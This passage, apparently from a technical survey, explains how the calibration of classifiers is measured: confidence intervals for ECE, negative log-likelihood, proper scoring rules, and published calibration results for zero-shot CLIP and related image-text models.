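An ECE reported without an interval doesn't show how much of it is noise. Many researchers compute an interval by bootstrapping: they repeatedly resample the test set with replacement and recompute the score each time. Sun and colleagues, in a paper revised in July 2026, show that bootstrap intervals for the squared version of ECE can contain the true value much less often than the intended 90%. This happened in simulations with 100 data points when the calibration error was small, likely because resampling repeats some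 answers, which then look like consistent miscalibration.

One method for computing confidence intervals for expected calibration error treats calibrated and miscalibrated models separately, because the estimate fluctuates differently in the two cases, and allows the interval to include zero. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, a DenseNet corrected by temperature scaling had an error of 5.2%, with a 90% interval from 4.3% to 6.0%. The same architecture trained with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, had an error of 7.7%, with an interval from 6.8% to 8.4%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference is more than noise. A third training method had an error of 5.6%, with an interval from 4.6% to 6.4%, which is too close to the temperature scaling result to tell which is better calibrated.

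The method used to compute a confidence interval can change whether a model appears miscalibrated. Sun and colleagues estimated a calibration error of 4.5% for a system that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and other data. The bootstrap interval was 3.0% to 11.3%, which excludes zero and would mean the system is miscalibrated. Their own method gave an interval of 0 to 8.3%, so the test data are consistent with both perfect calibration and an error of 8%.

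## Negative log-likelihood, and why it can disagree with calibration error

ECE concerns only the answer that a model ranks first. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends on the probability of the correct answer, whatever its rank. For $n$ test items,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln f_{y_i}(x_i),$$

where $f_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability of the correct class $y_i$ for the input $x_i$. Lower is better, and a score of zero requires a probability of 1 on every correct answer. Papers also call this quantity log loss, cross-entropy or negative log predictive density (NLPD). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits.

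In the CLIP example of the first section, the logits for "dog", "wolf" and "cat" were 30, 27 and 25. The NLL is 0.055 if the image shows a dog, 3.055 if it shows a wolf and 5.055 if it shows a cat. Halving the multiplier from 100 to 50 changes these numbers to 0.266, 1.766 and 2.766. Lower confidence therefore raises the NLL by 0.21 nats when the top answer is right and lowers it by 1.29 or 2.29 when it is wrong. Temperature scaling sets the multiplier to minimize the average NLL on labelled examples.

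### The scale of NLL

A uniform guess over $K$ classes gives the correct one a probability of $1/K$, so its NLL is $\ln K$ nats. That is 0.69 for two classes, 1.39 for four, 4.61 for 100 and 6.91 for 1,000. An NLL of 1.3 is barely better than guessing on a four-option exam but far better than guessing on ImageNet, so NLLs on different label sets are not comparable. Changing the list of classes changes the NLL even for the same image. Adding "puppy" to the three animals, as in the first section, raises the NLL of the dog image from 0.055 to 0.354.

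The quantity $e^{-\text{NLL}}$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the correct answers, so an NLL of 1.3 corresponds to a mean probability of 0.27. A uniform guess can be too easy a baseline when the classes are imbalanced. If 90% of a two-class test set belongs to one class, always predicting the class frequencies gives an NLL of 0.325 nats, compared with 0.693 for a uniform guess.

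The loss from a single answer has no upper limit. A probability of 0.01 on the correct answer adds 4.6 nats, and a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.98 and gets 990 right, and that it puts 0.01 on the correct answer in each of the ten errors. The 990 right answers contribute 20 nats and the ten errors contribute 46. The mean NLL is therefore 0.066, and 70% of it comes from 1% of the answers. The ECE is only the difference between the accuracy of 0.99 and the confidence of 0.98, which is 0.01.

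The same arithmetic makes NLL sensitive to wrong labels. Suppose the ten "errors" are mistakes in the answer key, and a second model assigns probability 0.999 to the correct answer on every question and 0.0001 to each of the ten wrong labels. Its NLL is 0.093, which is worse than the first model's, and its ECE is about the same. On a test set with even 1% wrong labels, a small difference in NLL between two very accurate models may reflect the label errors more than the quality of the models.

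NLL is infinite when the correct answer gets a probability of exactly zero. This can easily happen with stated confidences, since language models often write "100%", which leaves zero for the correct answer if they are wrong. Evaluators usually replace zeros with a small positive floor. One such error in 1,000 answers adds 0.014 to the NLL with a floor of $10^{-6}$ and 0.035 with a floor of $10^{-15}$.

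NLL is much easier to estimate than ECE. It is an average over answers, so it needs no bins and its test-set value is unbiased. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the individual losses divided by $\sqrt{n}$, which can still be large when a few answers account for most of the total loss.

### Proper scoring rules

NLL is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, defines this through a divergence. If the true probabilities are $q$, the divergence of a report $p$ is its expected score minus the expected score of reporting $q$ itself. A score is proper if the divergence is never negative, and strictly proper if it is zero only when $p = q$. For NLL it equals

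$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k},$$

the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To see that it is never negative, use the fact that $\ln t \le t - 1$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Then

$$-\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k} \le \sum_k q_k\left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right) \le 0,$$

where the sums run over the classes with $q_k > 0$. Equality requires $p_k = q_k$ for every class.

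For example, suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected NLL of 0.611. Reporting 0.6 gives 0.632, 0.8 gives 0.639, 0.9 gives 0.765 and 0.99 gives 1.389. Expected NLL rises only slightly when the reported probability is close to the true one, but extreme overconfidence more than doubles it.

ECE isn't an average of scores for individual answers, so the definition applies to it only loosely. The true probabilities have an exact ECE of zero, the lowest possible value, but so do many other reports. For example, both models in the first section's comparison have an ECE of zero. If we score each model's confidence on whether its answer is right, the model with a constant confidence of 0.80 has an NLL of 0.500, and the model with confidences of 0.98 or 0.62 has an NLL of 0.381. A forecaster who could produce the second set of confidences would have the same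 ECE if they reported 0.80 every time.

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, go further and argue that constant uniform predictions minimise ECE, which would make an infinite temperature optimal. A uniform guess does have an ECE of zero if the classes are equally common, because its confidence and accuracy are both $1/K$. But raising the temperature to any finite value leaves the top-ranked class unchanged, so a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet keeps that accuracy as its confidence falls towards 0.001, and its ECE approaches 0.76.

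The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the other common strictly proper score. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, counting 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(f_k(x_i) - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\right)^2.$$

Some papers divide the Brier score by the number of classes $K$, so comparing Brier scores across papers takes the same care as comparing ECE. Without that division, the score for a single answer is at most 2. Lowering the probability on the correct class from 0.01 to 0.0001 hardly changes the Brier score but doubles the NLL. Unlike NLL, the Brier score also depends on how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. With 0.6 on the correct class, it is 0.32 if one wrong class gets the other 0.4 and 0.20 if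 four wrong classes get 0.1 each. The two scores can also rank models differently. Suppose one model puts 0.99 on the correct class in 99 of 100 two-class questions and $10^{-9}$ in the last, while another always puts 0.85 on the correct class. The first has the better Brier score (0.020 against 0.045) but the worse NLL (0.217 against 0.163). Such reversals seem to be uncommon in practice, since Ashukha and colleagues found a high correlation between the two scores across many image classifiers.

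### Splitting NLL into three parts

A model can have a high NLL because its probabilities don't match the frequencies, because it fails to use information in the input, or because the input doesn't settle the answer. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) separates these causes exactly, for NLL and every other proper score.

Take all inputs that receive the same list of probabilities $p$, and let $C$ be the actual class frequencies among them. Their average NLL is

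$$-\sum_k C_k \ln p_k = \sum_k C_k \ln\frac{C_k}{p_k} - \sum_k C_k \ln C_k.$$

The first term on the right is $\text{KL}(C \,\|\, p)$. The second is the entropy of the frequencies, which is the NLL that these inputs would have if the model replaced $p$ with $C$. Averaged over all lists, the entropy term becomes $H(Y \mid f(X))$, the uncertainty about the class that remains for someone who sees only the model's output. Someone who sees the input itself can't be more uncertain than that. The difference is the mutual information $I(Y; X \mid f(X))$, which is what the input reveals about the class beyond what the output reveals. Therefore

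$$\mathbb{E}[\text{NLL}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{KL}(C \,\|\, f(X))\right]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{I(Y; X \mid f(X))}_{\text{unused information}} + \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{irreducible uncertainty}}.$$

Suppose a test set has two equally common kinds of image. Class 1 is correct for 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. The table gives the split for four models. The second model is Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's example.

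| Probability of class 1 on each kind | Calibration loss | Unused information | Irreducible uncertainty | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.087 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.780 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.144 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.470 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

The model that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, and the one that gives 0.99 or 0.01 has an ECE of 0.09. The overconfident model still has a much lower NLL because only it distinguishes the two kinds of image.

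Each part has a different remedy. Any method that only transforms the output probabilities, such as temperature scaling, can reduce the calibration loss but not the other two parts. Reducing the unused information requires a different model, or at least different prompts. Irreducible uncertainty comes from the inputs and labels, for example a blurry photograph, an ambiguous class name or a wrong label in the answer key, and only better data can reduce it.

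Bröcker derived a related decomposition that starts with the uncertainty of someone who knows only how common each class is, subtracts the information the predictions give about the class, and adds the calibration loss. For the overconfident model in the table, this gives 0.693 − 0.368 + 0.144, which is 0.470 up to rounding. He also notes that one forecaster's poor calibration can outweigh another's lack of information, or the reverse, so there is no general rule for how a proper score will rank two miscalibrated forecasters.

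The calibration loss in this formula concerns full calibration, so nobody can measure it directly with 1,000 classes. But one can estimate a lower bound by fitting a correction, such as a temperature, on other data and measuring how much it reduces the NLL on the test set. In expectation, this reduction can't exceed the calibration loss, and it equals it only if the correction turns every list of predicted probabilities into the true class frequencies for the inputs that receive that list.

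### A small calibration loss guarantees a small ECE

The calibration loss limits how large the ECE can be:

$$\text{ECE} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{calibration loss}},$$

with the loss in nats. The proof rests on Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives in the two-outcome form needed here: if an event has probability $a$ and a forecaster reports $b$, then $|a - b| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$. The argument has four steps.

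1. Take the inputs that receive one particular list of probabilities. Merge all classes except the top-ranked one, so that the only outcomes are "right" and "wrong". Merging outcomes can lower the KL divergence but never raise it.
2. Apply Pinsker's inequality to these two outcomes. The gap between accuracy and confidence for this list is at most the square root of half its KL divergence.
3. Average the gaps over all lists. ECE is no larger than this average, because it groups all answers with the same confidence, and gaps in opposite directions can cancel within a group.
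4. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality). This turns the separate KL divergences into the calibration loss.

*RankSEG* (2022), a paper on image segmentation, combines Pinsker's inequality with Jensen's in much the same way to bound the error in predicted pixel probabilities.

A calibration loss of 0.02 nats guarantees an ECE of at most 0.10, and guaranteeing an ECE of at most 0.01 requires a loss of 0.0002. Since the calibration loss can't exceed the NLL, a low NLL also limits the ECE, but only weakly. For example, an NLL of 0.20 guarantees only that the ECE is at most 0.32. These limits apply to exact values computed from unlimited data. Binned estimates from small test sets can exceed them because sampling noise inflates the estimates.

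A low ECE does not guarantee a low calibration loss, for two reasons. First, top-label ECE leaves out the lower-ranked classes. The previous section's classifier that overstated wolves and understated cats has an ECE of zero but a calibration loss of 0.22 nats. Second, KL divergence grows without limit as a reported probability approaches 0 or 1, while a gap in confidence can't exceed 1. If two-class answers are right 99% of the time, a confidence of 0.9999 gives an ECE of 0.01 and a calibration loss of 0.036 nats. Raising the confidence to 0.999999999 leaves the ECE at 0.01 but increases the loss to 0.151 nats. A user who sets a threshold at 0.95 wouldn't notice the difference, but it would matter a great deal to someone who multiplies many such probabilities together.

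### Two models that ECE and NLL rank differently

In another example, two new models, A and B, answer the same yes-or-no questions. A always has a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. B always has a confidence of 0.9 and is right 85% of the time.

| | ECE | NLL | Calibration loss | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.435 | 0.012 | 0.423 |

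B's NLL is $-0.85 \ln 0.9 - 0.15 \ln 0.1 = 0.435$. With a confidence of 0.85, its NLL would be 0.423, so its calibration loss is 0.012 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, B's ECE can be at most $\sqrt{0.012/2} \approx 0.08$, and it is actually 0.05.

The last column combines unused information and irreducible uncertainty, which these numbers alone don't separate. B's answers leave at most 0.423 nats of uncertainty, so the irreducible part can't be larger than that. If A is equally accurate on its "yes" and "no" answers, at least 0.25 of its 0.673 nats must be information it didn't use. This is about 20 times B's calibration loss, which is why B has the lower NLL despite its overconfidence.

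B could be far more overconfident and still have a lower NLL than A. With a confidence of 0.98 and the same 85% accuracy, its ECE would be 0.13 and its NLL 0.604. Its NLL would become worse than A's only at a confidence of about 0.99.

Which model is more useful depends on what the user does with the probabilities. Suppose acting on a right answer gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses 2, so that acting is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above two thirds. A user who takes the confidences at face value never acts on A's answers but does act on B's, gaining 0.55 per question on average. If a wrong answer instead loses 7, the break-even point rises to 0.875. The user still acts on B's answers because their stated confidence is 0.9, but only 85% of them are right, so the user loses 0.20 per question on average. With A, the same user would not act and so would avoid this loss.

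Every proper score amounts to a weighted average of losses over decisions like these. The Brier score weights all break-even points equally, and NLL puts far more weight on those near 0 and 1. Neither weighting may fit a user with one particular decision to make. B's problem is also much easier to fix than A's. Anyone with some labelled examples can lower B's confidence to 0.85, but adjusting A's confidence will not make its answers more informative.

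### The same disagreement in zero-shot CLIP

Real zero-shot results show similar disagreements. Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, tested ways of improving the probabilities of image-text models without retraining them. Their own method, BayesVLM, treats some of the model's weights as uncertain. It starts from the matrices at the end of CLIP's image and text encoders, which project into the shared space.

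1. It replaces each of the two matrices with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights would hardly have affected the training loss, and narrow where it would have mattered. This is known as a Laplace approximation. Baumann and colleagues estimated the widths from about 327,000 image-text pairs.
2. Every image and sentence then has a distribution of possible embeddings, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension.
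3. The expected cosine similarity of an image $g$ and a text $h$ is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i \mu_{g,i}\,\mu_{h,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\mu_{g,i}^2 + \sigma_{g,i}^2\right)}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\mu_{h,i}^2 + \sigma_{h,i}^2\right)}}.$$

4. A second formula gives the variance of the cosine. A further approximation uses both the mean and the variance to compute class probabilities, which come out less concentrated when the cosines are more uncertain.

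If the variance adds 10% to the squared length of both embeddings, the expected cosine shrinks by a factor of 1.1. Temperature scaling also shrinks the logits, but by the same factor for every image. BayesVLM shrinks them more for images and texts that it treats as more uncertain.

Baumann and colleagues tuned both methods on labelled ImageNet images by minimising NLL, not ECE. They used the validation images to choose the temperature, and 1,097 images from 100 classes to choose the BayesVLM setting that controls how wide the distributions are. Neither method used labels from the datasets in the table below, so this is a test of how well settings from ImageNet transfer.

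The results are for an openly available CLIP model, OpenCLIP ViT-B-32. Food-101 contains photographs of dishes, Flowers-102 photographs of flower species, and CIFAR-100 small images of everyday objects and animals. Test-time augmentation combines a model's predictions for many altered copies of each image.

| Method | Food-101 NLL | Food-101 ECE | Flowers-102 NLL | Flowers-102 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE |
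|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 0.70 | 3.91% | 1.90 | 6.59% | 0.97 | 6.31% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.69 | 4.74% | 1.67 | 5.51% | 0.94 | 3.07% |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.67 | 4.18% | 1.86 | 9.63% | 1.26 | 5.27% |
| BayesVLM | 0.68 | 1.69% | 1.73 | 4.22% | 0.95 | 1.92% |

On Food-101, temperature scaling lowered NLL by 0.01 but made ECE worse. Scaling changed no answers and is reversible, so the scaled probabilities contain the same information as the original ones, and the fall in NLL must come from the calibration loss. If that fall is more than rounding and noise, the full list of probabilities became better calibrated while the top-ranked probability became worse calibrated. Plausibly, the ImageNet temperature spread the probabilities out, which would reduce the loss from confident errors but could leave the top answers underconfident. The standard error of the NLL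 fell from 0.0094 to 0.0073, which is consistent with fewer extreme losses, but the published numbers don't show whether the confidences ended up too low.

Flowers-102 shows how much ECE can miss. Temperature scaling lowered the NLL by 0.23 nats, so the original calibration loss was probably at least that large. A loss of 0.23 nats allows an ECE of up to 34% by the inequality above, but the measured ECE was only 6.59%. Most of the loss probably came from images where the model gave the correct species an extremely low probability, and top-label ECE does not depend on whether that probability was 0.01 or 0.00001.

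On Flowers-102, BayesVLM has the better ECE (4.22% against 5.51%), but temperature scaling has the better NLL (1.67 against 1.73). Their accuracies are almost equal, at 68.9% and 69.0%. BayesVLM can change the ranking of the classes, so we can't attribute the NLL difference to the calibration loss alone. The differences are also modest for a test set of about 6,100 images. The standard errors of the two NLLs are between 0.03 and 0.04, and with 15 equal-mass bins even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 1.5%. The two measures disagree in the same direction on CIFAR-100 and on the scene dataset SUN397, where the NLLs differ by only 0.01.

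Test-time augmentation gives the clearest cases of disagreement. Compared with unmodified CLIP, it moved NLL and ECE in opposite directions on five of the seven datasets that Baumann and colleagues used. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 65.6% and made NLL much worse, but ECE improved, so an engineer who chose methods by ECE alone would have adopted it. On Food-101, SUN397 and the action dataset UCF101, it raised accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.3 points and improved NLL, but ECE got worse.

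Baumann and colleagues report that BayesVLM had a lower NLL than unmodified CLIP on every dataset, and conclude that BayesVLM is less overconfident when it is wrong. This is likely, given that accuracy barely changed on most datasets, but NLL alone can't establish it. On UCF101, for example, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, which would lower the NLL even without a change in overconfidence. The lower ECEs are better evidence that the confidences improved, at least for the top-ranked answers.

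### Is NLL a calibration metric?

Many papers treat NLL as a measure of calibration. Yang and colleagues list NLL and the Brier score among measures of calibration error. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compare 83 CLIP models with 127 other image classifiers in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, and write that a lower ECE or NLL indicates better calibration. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn--ABERS Predictors* (2022) makes the same claim about log loss. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) reports NLL as an additional calibration metric, although it also describes NLL as a strictly proper score that is sensitive to extreme confidences. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), on language models, lists NLL under calibration metrics but introduces ECE as the way to measure miscalibration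 directly.

The usage is accurate when a researcher compares the same model on the same data before and after temperature scaling. The unused information and the irreducible uncertainty stay fixed, so any change in expected NLL is a change in calibration loss. NLL is arguably the better measure for this comparison, because it covers the whole list of probabilities and needs no bins.

The claim is wrong for comparisons between different models. Model A is perfectly calibrated and Model B is not, yet B's NLL is lower by 0.24 nats. When a paper reports a lower NLL for a large model than for a small one, the difference may show only that the large model is more accurate.

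Training a model to minimise NLL does not ensure that it will be calibrated. Minderer and colleagues point out that NLL, as a strictly proper score, guarantees calibration only at its minimum and with unlimited data, and that a poorly fitting model or overfitting can break this guarantee. The case for expecting calibration is weaker still for zero-shot CLIP, because it was trained to minimise NLL for matching images with captions, not for choosing from a user's list of classes.

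### Allowing for accuracy when comparing NLL

One of two remedies in use is to compare models only after giving each its best temperature. Ashukha and colleagues recommend this because the temperature a model happens to have after training can determine the ranking. They call the log-likelihood at the best temperature the calibrated log-likelihood. In one of their ImageNet experiments, they added test-time augmentation to an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions they averaged. The augmentation worsened the log-likelihood without temperature scaling but improved it with scaling. In other experiments, temperature scaling removed most of the apparent advantage of several Bayesian methods over ordinary networks.

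To avoid fitting the temperature on the data used for scoring, they split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on one half, measure NLL on the other, and swap. They repeat this five times with new splits and average the results.

Comparing models by their NLL after temperature scaling is fairer, but it removes calibration loss from the score instead of isolating it. For A and B, the gap in NLL grows from 0.238 to 0.250 after each gets its best confidence. The experiments show the same effect, with a correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy above 0.86 before temperature scaling and above 0.95 after it. Calibrated NLL is therefore close to a finer-grained measure of accuracy, and a good value is weak evidence of whether the model's original probabilities were right. Calibrated NLL also requires labels from the target task. All the classifiers in that study were trained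 on the task and tested on similar images.

Minderer and colleagues instead adjust NLL for accuracy. They plot NLL against the error rate for a set of models, fit a straight line $\beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{error}$, and report how far each model lies above or below it. A model below the line has a better NLL than its accuracy predicts. With this adjustment, the relationships between families of image classifiers looked largely the same for NLL and the Brier score as for ECE, which is some evidence that their conclusions don't depend on ECE's binning.

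The adjusted score still doesn't measure calibration. It is relative to the models in the comparison, so a model exactly on the line is typical of them and may be badly calibrated if they are too. The score also still includes differences in discrimination. The two models from the first section, with NLLs of 0.500 and 0.381, are both right 80% of the time, so the line predicts the same NLL for both. Their adjusted scores therefore differ by the full 0.119 nats, even though both models are perfectly calibrated. The straight line is also an approximation. For a calibrated model with the same confidence on every two-class answer, NLL is a curved function of the error rate, so models at the extremes can lie off the line for that reason alone.

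To see how much of an NLL is due to miscalibration, one can report it with and without a fitted temperature, using Ashukha and colleagues' way of splitting the test set. The difference is a lower limit on the calibration loss, apart from sampling noise. For a zero-shot model, it also helps to report the NLL with a temperature fitted on another dataset, such as ImageNet. The difference between this NLL and the one with the temperature fitted on the target dataset measures how much higher the NLL is when the user has no labels for fitting the temperature.

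## How well calibrated zero-shot image-text models are

Published ECEs for unmodified image-text models range from about 0.03 to more than 0.35, depending on the model and the images. The first large comparison that included CLIP found it well calibrated. Later comparisons, with many more models, showed that calibration depends heavily on the training data.

### CLIP among ImageNet classifiers

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that modern neural networks were poorly calibrated and that larger networks tended to be worse. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues checked whether this was still true, using 180 image classifiers from 16 families. They estimated ECE with 100 equal-mass bins on 40,000 ImageNet validation images and used the other 10,000 to fit temperatures. They repeated the measurements on altered or newly collected versions of ImageNet.

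The old trend had largely disappeared. Vision transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, two recent architectures without convolutions, were among the most accurate and best calibrated models. Within most families, larger models still had slightly higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet images, but on heavily corrupted images they were usually better calibrated than smaller ones.

CLIP was the only zero-shot family Minderer and colleagues tested, and their list of main models includes just two CLIP models, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with a small vision transformer. All the other models had learned from ImageNet's labelled training images. Minderer and colleagues concluded that CLIP's ECE was low for a model with its accuracy. Their use of 100 bins can't explain this result, because the sampling noise it adds would have disadvantaged CLIP relative to the more accurate classifiers.

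Minderer and colleagues also tested whether the amount of pretraining data explained the differences in calibration between model families. They compared BiT classifiers pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, then fine-tuned on ImageNet and corrected by temperature scaling. The smallest BiT model had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, and a larger one had 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236, so ECE did not consistently rise or fall with more data. From this and similar results, they suggested that architecture was a major influence on calibration and that pretraining data mattered much less. Later evidence on zero-shot CLIP models suggests the opposite.

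### Training data can outweigh the CLIP method

Two models were weak evidence for a conclusion about CLIP in general. Both also came from OpenAI, which had trained them on its own collection of 400 million image-text pairs (called WIT in later papers). Other groups have since trained CLIP models on open datasets, especially LAION, a collection of web images with their captions. This let Tu and colleagues compare CLIP models trained on different data.

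Their first study covered 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 127 ImageNet classifiers with no image-text pretraining. The zero-shot models had various image encoders and had learned from either WIT or LAION, with between 80 million and 2 billion pairs. Tu and colleagues measured ECE and NLL on ImageNet and on six related test sets:

- ImageNet-V2, new photographs collected by the original procedure
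- ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions
- ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches
- ImageNet-A, photographs selected because a ResNet-50 classifier got them wrong
- ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings
- ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which contains video frames

Zero-shot CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than the ImageNet classifiers. When Tu and colleagues plotted calibration against accuracy, models trained on WIT formed a separate cluster from those trained on LAION. Models trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION were much worse calibrated than standard classifiers. Some models trained on subsets of LAION had similar accuracy but quite different calibration. The favourable result of 2021 was correct for the models tested, but it reflected OpenAI's training data as much as the CLIP method.

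*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) extends the study to 84 zero-shot and 44 fine-tuned CLIP models. It includes tables as well as plots, which makes this easier to check. Many of the new models were trained on parts of CommonPool, which comes from the same web crawl as LAION. The table shows results for two image encoders. Accuracy is averaged over the seven test sets. The ECEs are measured without temperature scaling on the test sets that the paper uses to study distribution shift.

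| Training data | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 ECE | ViT-L/14 accuracy | ViT-L/14 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| DFN, 2 billion pairs | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| CommonPool, filtered by a CLIP model | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

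(The ViT-L/14 models in the last two rows used a larger version of CommonPool than the ViT-B/16 models.)

ECE ranges from 0.03 to 0.17 among models with the ViT-L/14 encoder. Two of these models have the same accuracy, 0.72, but ECEs of 0.03 and 0.11. Sampling noise is too small to explain this difference, since a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of only about 0.01 with 10,000 images and 15 bins.

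OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the most direct link to the 2021 result, had an accuracy of 0.59 and an ECE of 0.05. The LAION model with the same encoder and number of training pairs had an accuracy of 0.61 and an ECE of 0.13. Testing only the OpenAI model would have led to the conclusion that CLIP is well calibrated, which testing only the LAION model probably would not have supported.

Filtering the training data did not reliably improve calibration. Models trained on MetaCLIP and DFN, two datasets selected for quality, were more accurate than the LAION models, and some were also better calibrated. But using a CLIP model to filter CommonPool raised accuracy and made ECE worse with both encoders. Tu and colleagues conclude that such filtering has little effect on calibration, though their table arguably shows a larger effect, with ECE falling by up to 0.08 in some comparisons and rising by up to 0.05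 in others. Neither a model's accuracy nor how carefully its data was selected predicts its ECE, which makes it harder to choose a model.

In the BiT experiment, by contrast, the amount of pretraining data hardly mattered, perhaps because BiT was then fine-tuned on ImageNet and temperature-scaled. Either step could have removed differences left by pretraining. Temperature scaling alone narrows the range of the six ViT-L/14 models from 0.03–0.17 to 0.03–0.06. This suggests that the training data mostly affects a CLIP model's overall confidence, which a user can't easily correct without labelled images.

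The size of the difference in ECE also matters when choosing between models. Minderer and colleagues estimated the cost of using different classifiers when a user can either accept an answer or pay a fixed amount to have a person check it. They compared two vision transformers with error rates of 0.118 and 0.194. The more accurate one had the worse ECE, 0.017 against 0.010, but was cheaper to use at every cost and checking rate they tried. Most other pairs gave similar results, and they advised choosing the more accurate model in this situation. That advice may not apply to zero-shot models. Accuracy easily outweighs a difference of 0.007 in ECE, but the difference between the unfiltered CommonPool model and the 400-million-pair LAION model is 0.14.

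The two studies by Tu and colleagues contradict each other on fine-tuning. In the first, they write that CLIP models tend to have higher accuracy and lower calibration error after fine-tuning on ImageNet. In the second, they write that accuracy and calibration error both rise on every test set. They probably meant this in the first study too, because both papers describe a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, and there would be no trade-off if both improved.

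Both studies show NLL only in plots. They report that after temperature scaling, CLIP models with higher accuracy generally had lower NLL, and they interpret the lower NLL as a sign of better calibration. But it may only reflect the higher accuracy, as the previous section explained. For unmodified zero-shot models, ECE is therefore the clearer evidence about calibration, despite the problems with estimating ECE.

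### SigLIP and other training methods

Tu and colleagues also tested models that differ from CLIP in more than their training data. Besides SigLIP, they included BLIP-2, which connects an image encoder to a large language model, and ViTamin, an image encoder that combines convolutions with a transformer.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
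| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| ViTamin-L | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| ViTamin-Base | 0.62 | 0.37 |

Tu and colleagues call SigLIP weak on calibration in a summary but praise its low calibration error in the main text. SigLIP's ECE is slightly higher than CLIP's and well below that of most LAION models, which fits the main text better. SigLIP's confidence also depends on whether an evaluator applies a softmax or a sigmoid to its logits, as the earlier example of prediction sets showed, so an ECE of 0.07 reflects both the model and that choice.

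ViTamin-L has the highest accuracy in the table but the second-worst ECE. ViTamin-Base has an ECE of 0.37 at an accuracy of 0.62, so its average confidence would be about 0.99 if it were overconfident throughout, or about 0.25 if it were underconfident throughout. Near-certainty about almost every sketch and sculpture seems unlikely, so the model is probably underconfident, perhaps because the multiplier on its cosine similarities doesn't suit the task. A badly chosen multiplier can't fully explain ViTamin-L's ECE, because temperature scaling only lowered it from 0.21 to 0.17.

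None of these comparisons includes SigLIP 2, the 2025 successor to SigLIP. SigLIP's results are a poor guide to SigLIP 2's, because the two models were trained differently and ECE varies a lot even among CLIP models with the same encoder.

### Medical images

ImageNet contains mostly everyday objects and animals, which are common in web data. Medical images are a harder test, and wrong confidences can do more damage there. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight image-text models on nine datasets of retinal photographs, tissue samples and chest X-rays. Four are OpenAI's CLIP models. The other four learned from medical images and text: MedCLIP from chest X-rays, PLIP and QuiltNet from pathology images, and BioMedCLIP from 15 million figures and captions in biomedical papers. The benchmark is from August 2026, but the models are from 2021 to 2023.

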